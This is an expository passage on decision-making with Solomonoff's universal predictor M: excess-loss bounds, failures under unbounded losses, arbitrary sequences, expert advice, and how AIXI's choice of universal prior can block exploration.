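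Predicting the most likely symbol is a special case. Here the actions are the symbols, and the loss is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one (0–1 loss). The expected loss of guessing a is 1 − μ(a|x), so the best guess is a symbol a that maximises μ(a|x).

### What one decision can cost

A tiny change in the forecast can change the action. If the true chance of rain is 12.6% and M's estimate is 12.4%, the better choice is sunglasses under M and an umbrella under μ. Hutter notes that, for this reason, convergence of the forecasts does not prove that M's choices converge to μ's. But near the threshold the two actions are almost equally good. At a 12.6% chance of rain, the sunglasses have an expected loss of 0.126 and the umbrella 0.1252, so the wrong choice adds 0.0008 to the expected loss.

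This holds for every loss function with values between 0 and 1. Write p(b) for μ(b|x) and q(b) for M(b|x), and let a* be the best action under μ and â the best action under M. The excess loss of â is

Σ p(b)·(ℓ(b,â) − ℓ(b,a*)).

If we replace p(b) with q(b), this sum becomes zero or negative, because â has the lowest M-expected loss. Subtracting the second sum from the first can therefore only increase it:

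excess loss ≤ Σ (p(b) − q(b))·(ℓ(b,â) − ℓ(b,a*)) ≤ Σ |p(b) − q(b)|.

The last step holds because two losses between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1.

With μ-probability one, the right side tends to zero, and so does the excess loss. The sum includes symbols that don't occur, but it depends only on the difference between each symbol's probabilities under M and μ. If M gives a symbol a thousand times its true probability, the symbol still adds almost nothing to the sum as long as both probabilities are tiny. The argument holds even if â and a* are different actions, so the failure of Vitányi and Li's claim about maximising doesn't affect it.

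By Pinsker's inequality, the square of Σ |p(b) − q(b)| is at most twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence at that step. The expected divergences sum to at most ln(1/w), so

the expected sum of the squared excess losses is at most 2·ln(1/w).

Hutter proves this for Bayesian mixtures in general. For M, the right side is 2·ln 2·K(μ), up to an additive constant.

### Few clear mistakes, cheap near-ties

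Call a choice a clear mistake if its expected loss is at least g above the minimum. Each clear mistake contributes at least g² to the sum of squares, so the expected number of clear mistakes is at most

2·ln 2·K(μ)/g².

With K(μ) = 100 and g = 0.1, this is about 13,900 over the whole infinite sequence.

For 0–1 loss with two symbols, guessing the less probable symbol raises the expected loss by exactly the difference between the two true probabilities. If they always differ by at least g, every such guess is a clear mistake, so the bound covers all of them. An excess loss of at least g is at most its own square divided by g, so the bound also limits the total excess loss to 2·ln 2·K(μ)/g, or about 1,390 extra errors in the example. Hutter also shows that this total is finite, but his bound for the same case is about 27,700. Halving g quadruples the bound on the number of mistakes but only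 doubles the bound on their total excess loss.

The actual number of clear mistakes is very unlikely to be far above these figures. The total difference Σ |p(b) − q(b)| is at most twice the square root of the Hellinger distance, so a mistake that loses 0.1 requires a Hellinger distance of at least 0.0025. Hutter and Muchnik's tail bound puts the chance that these distances add up to 89.3 or more at no more than one in 22,000, so the chance of about 35,700 or more clear mistakes is also at most one in 22,000.

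Mistakes that each add less than g to the expected loss may go on forever. The two sources with fading biases, A and B, show how small these losses can be. When A is the true source, the mixture of the two may give tails the higher probability at every toss, although heads is always slightly more probable. Predicting tails on toss n raises the probability of error by 1/(n+1). Over the first million tosses, predicting with the mixture produces at most 13.4 more errors on average than predicting with A, which produces about half a million. The average number of extra errors grows without limit, but only like the logarithm of the number of tosses.

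### The total over many decisions

Over n steps, the expected total excess loss from near-ties and clear mistakes together is at most √(2n·ln(1/w)), because a sum of n numbers is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares. Merhav and Feder published this bound in 1998. The corresponding bound on the average excess per step shrinks like 1/√n. With K(μ) = 100, the total excess over a million steps is at most about 11,800, or 1.2% of the largest possible loss.

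This bound is wasteful when someone who knows μ would lose very little. Let L be that person's expected total loss over n steps, and write D for ln(1/w). Hutter proves that the expected total loss of someone who relies on M exceeds L by at most

D + √(4LD + D²).

With K(μ) = 100, D is about 69.3. If L is 10,000 over a million steps, the excess is at most about 1,740. If L is 0, as when the source is deterministic and some action always has zero loss, the excess is at most 139, however long the sequence. In general, M's total loss stays finite if L does, and the ratio of the two losses tends to 1 if L grows without limit.

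To prove this, Hutter compares the expected losses at each step. Let l be the expected loss of the best action under μ, and d the divergence. For every A > 0, the expected loss of M's action is at most

(1 + A)·l + (2 + 1/A)·d.

He reduces the inequality to the case of two symbols and checks that case by calculus. Summing the inequality over all steps gives a bound for every A, and the best choice, A = √(D/L), gives an excess of at most 2D + 2√(LD). A sharper version of the one-step inequality gives the bound above.

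Hutter later found a shorter proof of a similar bound, in which the square root of M's total loss exceeds √L by at most √(2D). The proof compares the square roots of the two actions' expected losses. For each symbol, it first subtracts the smaller of the two actions' losses from both, which leaves one of them at zero and can only widen the gap between the square roots. The Hellinger distance then limits how much the square root of either action's expected loss changes when M replaces μ, and the Hellinger distances have a finite expected sum. With L = 10,000, this bound allows an excess loss of about 2,490, compared with 1,740 under the earlier bound.

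#### Could another rule do better?

For mixtures in general, the bound is as good as possible. Hutter considers coin tosses in which one side is always slightly more likely, and a list determines which side that is on each toss. Suppose there are 10,000 tosses, the favoured side has a probability of 55%, and all 2^10,000 lists have the same weight. Past tosses then don't help predict the next one, and the mixture's forecast is always ½. Someone who knows the list makes 4,500 errors on average. Any predictor that doesn't know the list makes 5,000 errors on average over all lists, so on some list it makes at least 500 more errors than necessary. If the mixture always guesses heads, it makes 1,000 extra errors on the list that always favours tails.

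For 0–1 loss, the bound also holds if we replace D with the mixture's expected total squared error, which is 50 here. The bound is then exactly 1,000.

A rule that does better than the mixture's rule for some sources in the mixture must do worse for others. Suppose a rule did at least as well for every source and better for one. Its average loss, weighted by the mixture's weights, would then be lower than that of the mixture's rule. This is impossible because the mixture's rule is constructed to minimise that average.

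#### A betting game

Hutter also uses the bound to estimate when a gambler who relies on M starts to make a profit. A dealer has two dice, one with two black and four white faces and the other with four black and two white. A deterministic rule, such as one based on the digits of π, selects the die for each throw. The player pays $3 per round and receives $5 for naming the right colour. A player who knows the rule bets on the more likely colour and earns an average of 33 cents per round.

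With K(μ) = 100, Hutter's bound guarantees that a player who relies on M has a positive expected total after about 22,900 rounds. We can improve on this because the likelier colour always leads by 1/3 in probability, so the choice is never close. The expected number of extra wrong guesses is at most 2·69.3/(1/3), or about 416. These cost the player about $2,080, which an average profit of 33 cents per round covers after about 6,240 rounds.

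*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concludes from results like these that, leaving computation aside, sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way". This description is fair for bounded losses but not for losses that can grow.

### An insurance problem

Suppose a machine breaks down on day n with probability ½·n^(−3), whatever happened before. These are the worn coin's probabilities, with 1 for a breakdown and 0 for a day without one. A breakdown on day n costs n², and the owner can insure against it for that day at a price of 1.

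An owner who knows μ never buys insurance. The expected loss on day n is n²·½·n^(−3) = 1/(2n), which is ½ on the first day and tends to zero. Over the first million days, the expected losses add up to about 7.2.

M gives a breakdown a much higher probability. Hutter proves that after every history x, M gives every possible symbol at the next position n a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). He takes every program that prints x and puts an instruction of about K(n) bits in front of it, as Wood and colleagues do in their proof that M loses probability. Here the instruction is to print the chosen symbol at position n and halt. Together, the new programs have a weight of order 2^(−K(n))·M(x).

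K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2·log₂ log₂ n plus a constant. The M-expected loss from a breakdown on day n is therefore at least of order

n²·2^(−K(n)) ≥ n/(log₂ n)².

This grows without limit, so from some day on, an owner who relies on M buys insurance every day, and the excess loss per day tends to 1 instead of 0. The difference between M's probability for a breakdown and the true one tends to 0, but the stakes grow faster than the difference shrinks. The off-sequence ratio matters here because M overrates a breakdown by a factor that grows without bound, and the n² in the loss makes this error large enough to affect the decision.

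The M-expected loss is especially high on days with short descriptions. If n = 2^k, it is at least of order n²/(log₂ n)². Ignoring constants, this is about 2.7 billion for day 2^20, compared with 2,600 from the general estimate for days of that size. The true expected loss on that day is less than one millionth.

These constants determine when the owner starts buying the needless insurance. If both were one millionth, the estimates would guarantee that the owner buys it on day 2^14 = 16,384 and on every later power of two, but they would guarantee that the owner buys it every day only after about 900 million days.

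At the higher price of n^1.5 on day n, an owner who relies on M refuses insurance on most days but buys it on every sufficiently large power of two. With probability one, the machine breaks down only finitely many times, so the sequence is computable, and Hutter's upper bound then limits M's probability for a breakdown to a constant times 2^(−K(n)). On most days this is at most of order 1/n, so the M-expected loss is at most of order n, and the owner refuses. By day N = 2^k, the last purchase alone has cost N^1.5, an average of √N per day so far.

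Hutter discusses these peaks at "magic" numbers when considering whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He admits that they look odd but doesn't find them absurd. People expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, for example, and some natural processes follow the powers of two. He also points out that on a sequence like this one, M's probabilities for the unexpected symbol have a finite sum, so the peaks can't be high too often. This is a good defence of M as a forecaster, but it doesn't help the owner of the machine, because probabilities with a finite sum can have an infinite sum once each is multiplied by n².

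### Which losses are safe

The simplest way to rule out the insurance problem is to require that all losses lie in one fixed interval. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) shows that the loss function may then change from step to step and even depend on the history. The bound on one decision's excess loss is the bound for losses between 0 and 1, multiplied by the width of the interval. In the insurance problem, the width on day n is n², so the bound is n²·Σ |p(b) − q(b)|, which need not tend to zero.

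Making the stakes grow more slowly does not solve the problem. Suppose a breakdown on day n costs B(n), where B is computable and unbounded. For each k, take the first day on which the cost is at least 4^k. A program can find this day from k, so M gives a breakdown on that day a probability of at least order 1/k². The M-expected loss is then at least of order 4^k/k², which grows without limit. So however slowly B grows, an owner who relies on M will pay a price of 1 infinitely often. If B(n) = log₂ n, the days in this construction are far apart: the first three are days 2^4, 2^16 and 2^64.

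*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) uses a similar construction, with hypotheses whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. It shows that the expected utilities of a computable utility function under algorithmic probability converge if and only if the function is bounded. Suppose a single contract covers all future breakdowns of our machine, and a breakdown on day n costs only n. The true expected total is the sum of ½·n^(−2), or about 0.82. The M-expected total is infinite, because its terms are at least of order 1/(log₂ n)². An owner who relies on M would therefore pay any finite price for the contract.

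*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the problem to choices between policies and lists several possible solutions. One could restrict the class of environments, or use an uncomputable utility function. For example, if the utility of a sequence of observations is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but has a finite expected value under every policy. One could also let utility depend on something other than the observations, though this doesn't guarantee convergence. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

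For decisions about the next symbol, unbounded losses can also be safe if no symbol's true probability gets close to zero. Suppose μ always gives every symbol a probability of at least some fixed ε > 0. Convergence in difference then implies convergence in ratio for every symbol, including those that don't occur. If no losses are negative, M's estimate of each action's expected loss is eventually within 1% of the true value, however large the losses are. The action with the lowest expected loss under M then has a true expected loss at most about 2% above the minimum. This guarantee is only relative, so if the minimum expected loss grows like n², the excess can grow too.

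Logarithmic loss, where the action is to announce a forecast, is also unbounded, but Hutter notes that no such restriction is necessary for it. M's expected total excess loss is at most ln(1/w) by dominance, even for the worn coin. If a forecaster announces M's small probability of a breakdown and the machine keeps working, the loss is only about as large as that probability, whereas the insurance decision on day 2^20 multiplies it by about 10^12.

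## Decisions outside the theorem's assumptions

The guarantees for someone who bases decisions on M assume that a computable measure μ generates the data and that actions don't affect the data. They also include a constant that depends on the universal machine used to define M. If no computable measure generates the data, every decision based on M can be wrong. If actions affect the data, a bad choice of universal machine can cause permanent harm.

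### Arbitrary sequences

In a mailing-list discussion on algorithmic information theory, *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Ebtekar (2022) asked whether the guarantees need a true μ. The question is whether, on an arbitrary sequence, a computable rival could have substantially lower actual losses, rather than expected ones, than someone who minimises the M-expected loss. The allowed margin may depend on the rival but not on the sequence. If no rival could do this, deciding by M would make sense even in a world with some incomputable structure, and probability would exist only in the decision-maker's reasoning.

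Hutter replied that mixtures still work for logarithmic loss, because dominance holds on every string.

For right-or-wrong guesses, Tor Lattimore showed that the stronger guarantee fails. A deterministic predictor always makes the same guess after the same data, so there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of its guess, and it makes T errors in T steps. On this sequence, a predictor that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1 make T errors between them, so one of them makes at most T/2. The first predictor's regret against that one, meaning the difference in their total losses, is therefore at least T/2.

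If the predictor guesses whichever bit M gives the higher probability, each bit of the bad sequence is the one M gives the lower probability. Ebtekar later worked out M's forecasts on this sequence. Each new bit gets at most half the probability M gave the string before it, so M(x) is at most 2^(−n), where x is the first n bits. M also dominates the fair coin, so M(x) is at least w·2^(−n) for some constant w > 0. The forecast for the bit that occurs is therefore never above ½, and it falls below ½ by any fixed amount only finitely many times, so it tends to ½.

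By Levin's criterion, the upper bound on M(x) also makes this sequence random for a fair coin. M's forecasts converge to the coin's, and its logarithmic loss is within a constant of the best that any computable predictor achieves, yet every guess is wrong. With real coin tosses, the chance of T wrong guesses in a row is 2^(−T).

Ebtekar also asked whether the sum of M's forecasts for 1 always stays close to the number of 1s. Nobody in the discussion settled this, but Hutter and Muchnik's M′ and their sequence α give a counterexample. With γ = 1/9, M′ gives every 1 in α a probability below ½, and below 5/14 if a 0 follows. Where j zeros remain before the next 1, M′ gives a 1 a probability of at most 2^(j+1)/(8 + 2^(j+1)). Weighting these bounds by how often each pattern occurs shows that the average forecast for 1 is at most 0.456, although half the bits of α are 1s. If a bookmaker used M′'s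 forecasts to price a bet at every step that paid $1 when the next bit was 1, they would lose at least $44,000 per million steps in the long run.

### Prediction with expert advice

Hutter's other suggestions change the available actions or the rule for choosing among them. Suppose the decision-maker may announce any number p between 0 and 1, and loses |b − p| if the next bit is b. The loss from announcing p then equals the expected loss from guessing 1 with probability p, so a deterministic rule can do as well as a randomised one.

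Minimising the M-expected loss still fails on the same sequence, because that loss is linear in p and so the best p is 0 or 1 unless M gives both bits equal probability. With a curved loss such as (b − p)², the best p is M's forecast (rescaled to sum to 1), which tends to ½ on that sequence. Hutter noted that for some convex losses, the regret can grow like log T instead of √T. Lattimore added that this generally requires curvature, either in the loss or in the set of actions.

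If the only actions are to guess 0 or 1, the predictor has to randomise. One method that does this is prediction with expert advice, which assumes nothing about the sequence and compares the predictor with a fixed pool of other predictors, called experts.

Suppose there are N experts. Each starts with a weight of 1, and we multiply an expert's weight by e^(−η) whenever it errs, where η is a small positive number. At each step, we pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copy its guess. Let pₜ be the chance that our guess at step t is wrong. By an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, step t multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηpₜ + η²/8). The total starts at N, and it can't fall below the weight e^(−ηE) of an expert who makes E errors. Taking logarithms gives

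p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T ≤ E + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With the best choice of η, our expected number of errors exceeds E by at most √(T·ln N/2). For 1,000 experts and a million steps, this is about 1,860 extra errors. The bound holds on every sequence, as long as the next bit doesn't depend on the random pick we are about to make.

*Computable universal online learning* (2025) extends this method to an infinite list of experts by dividing time into blocks. Block k has 2^k steps and uses only the first k experts, with their weights reset to be equal at the start, so the tenth expert joins after 1,022 steps. By the formula above, over the first 19 blocks, or about a million steps, the method makes on average at most about 3,900 more errors than the tenth expert.

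*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* uses all programs of a universal machine as experts. It describes the resulting algorithm as in a sense asymptotically optimal against any computable strategy, and says that a further construction makes it computable. By Putnam's argument, any computable randomised predictor errs at least about half the time on average on some computable sequence, while a program that prints that sequence never errs. A computable version must therefore exclude some rival strategies, such as those that take too long to run.

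Randomising recovers a weaker form of the guarantee Ebtekar wanted. The average regret per step tends to zero on every sequence, but the total regret can grow, and the predictor no longer chooses by M. According to Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the guarantees for expert advice hold in any environment but only relative to the given experts, whereas those for M hold relative to every predictor but only in expectation and in computable environments. Hutter finds it philosophically less compromising to make assumptions about predictors than about the world.

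### Actions that change the data

AIXI is Hutter's extension of Solomonoff prediction to an agent that acts. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Instead of M, AIXI uses a universal mixture ξ of environments, each of which gives the probability of any series of percepts given any series of actions. AIXI chooses its actions to maximise the ξ-expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

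Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one, but its estimates for actions it never takes need not converge.

Suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every day. Lever B either gives 1 every day or jams the machine, so that neither lever ever gives a reward again. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to the first possibility and 0.6 to the second. The expected reward from pulling B is 0.4 a day, so the agent pulls A. A gives the same rewards under both possibilities, so pulling it never changes the agent's probabilities, and the agent never tries B. If B would in fact give 1 every day, the agent forever receives 0.5 a day less than it could.

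This is worse than the off-sequence problem for a passive observer. The observer's forecasts for a symbol that doesn't occur still converge in difference, because dominance bounds an expected total that includes errors about that symbol. The agent never pulls lever B, so no such total includes its errors about B.

Predicting the agent's actions too does not avoid this problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines both a universal distribution over whole histories, including actions, and the one AIXI uses, which takes the actions as given. Under the distribution over whole histories, pulling B is literally an off-sequence symbol. The forecast for a percept e after B is M(xBe)/M(xB), and no convergence theorem covers this ratio if the agent follows a computable policy that never pulls B.

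#### A prior that prevents exploration

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy π, some universal mixture makes AIXI follow π for as long as π promises more than a tiny reward. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν. It behaves like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. For a small ε > 0, let

ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

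This ξ′ is also universal, because it contains ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign every percept the same probability, so their weights in ξ′ stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). If values range from 0 to 1, deviating from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is less than ε. Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected value under ξ stays above ε.

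Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with this prior also gets only a third right, which is worse than guessing at random. Yet ξ′ is almost as good a predictor as ξ. It is always at least 0.005·ξ, so its total logarithmic loss is less than 8 bits higher on any history, however long. That extra loss is small for a passive forecaster, but here replacing ξ with ξ′ determines what the agent does.

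Another of their constructions applies to an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. The universal machine first reads m random bits and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to swap for the other one. All actions then have the same expected results, so every policy is optimal.

Both constructions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at sequence prediction, because no threat about the future can deter it. These results refute Hutter's unproved expectation, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), that AIXI would be essentially independent of the machine.

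*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments with the weights of the universal prior, although AIXI need not do best in each environment. This claim is true but weak, since an AIXI that uses ξ′ is also optimal by the weights of ξ′.

#### The price of exploring

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the lever example, each draw has a 40% chance of making the agent try B, so it will eventually do so. If B is the good lever, the agent gains 0.5 a day for ever, and if not, it loses 0.5 a day for ever. By the agent's own probabilities, its expected long-run average falls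 from 0.5 to 0.4 a day.

Leike and Hutter describe the same trade-off for BayesExp, an exploring agent that Lattimore designed in 2013. In every computable environment and for every universal machine, the average gap between BayesExp's value and the best achievable value tends to zero with probability one. But BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward or to be extremely dangerous. An agent can also make the average gap tend to zero by falling into a trap, because its value is then compared only with the best value still achievable from inside the trap.

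Methods that use expert advice have a similar problem when actions affect the environment, because an expert's past record doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had followed that expert. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* proves convergence at a rate of t^(−1/10) in this setting, and says that one can improve the rate to nearly t^(−1/3). After a million steps, these rates are about 0.25 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

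Acting also makes M's missing probability matter. A passive decision-maker can ignore it when choosing a single action, because the same amount is missing whatever the action. In AIXI's mixture, the amount can differ between actions. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.45, with the remaining 0.1 missing. If missing probability means that the history ends with no further reward, the action is worth 0.45. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also considers treating it as ignorance, so that any way of distributing the missing 0.1 is possible. The action is then worth anything from 0.45 to 0.55, and whether it beats a guaranteed reward of 0.5 depends on how the agent handles ignorance.

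### Does the choice of machine wash out?

The choice of machine is also a problem for pure prediction. Suppose we have seen a million zeros. A mixture that gives weight 0.99 to the sequence of a million zeros followed by ones forever, and weight 0.01 to M, is universal. It gives a probability of at least 99% that the next bit is 1. Similarly, for any finite data and any next symbol, some universal semimeasure gives that symbol a probability close to 1.

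Another zero would rule out this hypothesis, but one can add more like it. For each k from 1 to T, the sequence of k − 1 zeros followed only by ones gets weight 2^(−k), and M gets the remaining 2^(−T). If the data are all zeros, this mixture guesses wrongly at each of the first T steps. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, concludes more generally that M's error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large, so they are compatible with arbitrarily poor decisions.

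The usual reply is that the effect of the choice of machine vanishes as the data accumulate. The effect on the average logarithmic loss per symbol does vanish on every sequence, because the total losses of any two universal semimeasures differ by at most a constant. If the data come from a computable μ, the effect on the forecasts also vanishes with probability one, because both semimeasures' forecasts then converge to μ's.

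The reply fails if it means that forecasts converge on every sequence. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, proves that for every universal machine there is another such that the two predictors' forecasts do not converge to each other on some sequence. His proof uses Hutter and Muchnik's random sequence. He also corrects a 2016 article of his that called any two such predictors asymptotically equivalent. By contrast, he notes that the predictors in a family studied by Carnap, which includes Laplace's rule, do converge to each other on every sequence, because they all approach the observed frequency.

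Even when forecasts converge, two predictors may keep making different choices. Suppose one forecaster gives A and B, the sources with fading biases, weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and another gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. They predict opposite sides of the coin whenever the likelihood ratio L is between 1/9 and 9. If A is the true source, L settles in that range with probability nearly 70%, by the same normal approximation as before. The forecasters then disagree on every toss from some point on. But as the biases fade, the two sides become almost equally likely, so each disagreement makes less and less difference to the expected loss. For passive decisions with bounded losses, the machine's effect on the expected loss per decision therefore tends to zero with probability one.

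The effect of the choice of machine need not disappear for an agent that acts, because no amount of data from following π changes the shares of ν and ξ in ξ′. The reply that this effect disappears with enough data also doesn't help anyone with a fixed amount of data, since the number of early errors depends on the machine and has no upper bound across all machines.

One could instead look for a machine that is more natural than the others. Markus Müller tried this in 2010 by letting universal machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them. Sterkenburg reports that no such distribution exists, and that Müller concluded that no similar approach could entirely remove the dependence on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter consider allowing only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs, but someone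 then has to choose the reference machine. Young proves that averaging over all universal machines gives another universal mixture, so one has to choose weights instead of a machine.

Solomonoff eventually accepted the choice of machine as a way to include prior information. This makes M a subjective starting point, like other Bayesian priors, but a predictor that uses M still learns every computable pattern.

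A computable approximation to M loses this advantage. Sterkenburg discusses a dilemma posed by Neth: defenders can't appeal to approximations to answer the objection about incomputability and also appeal to convergence to answer the objection about the choice of machine, because two approximations need not converge to each other. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which the predictor never assigns the next bit a probability above ½. An equal mixture of this predictor and a source that prints the sequence is also computable, and Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some choice of machine. If the sequence occurs, the mixture's probability for the next bit tends to 1, while the original predictor's stays at ½ or below.
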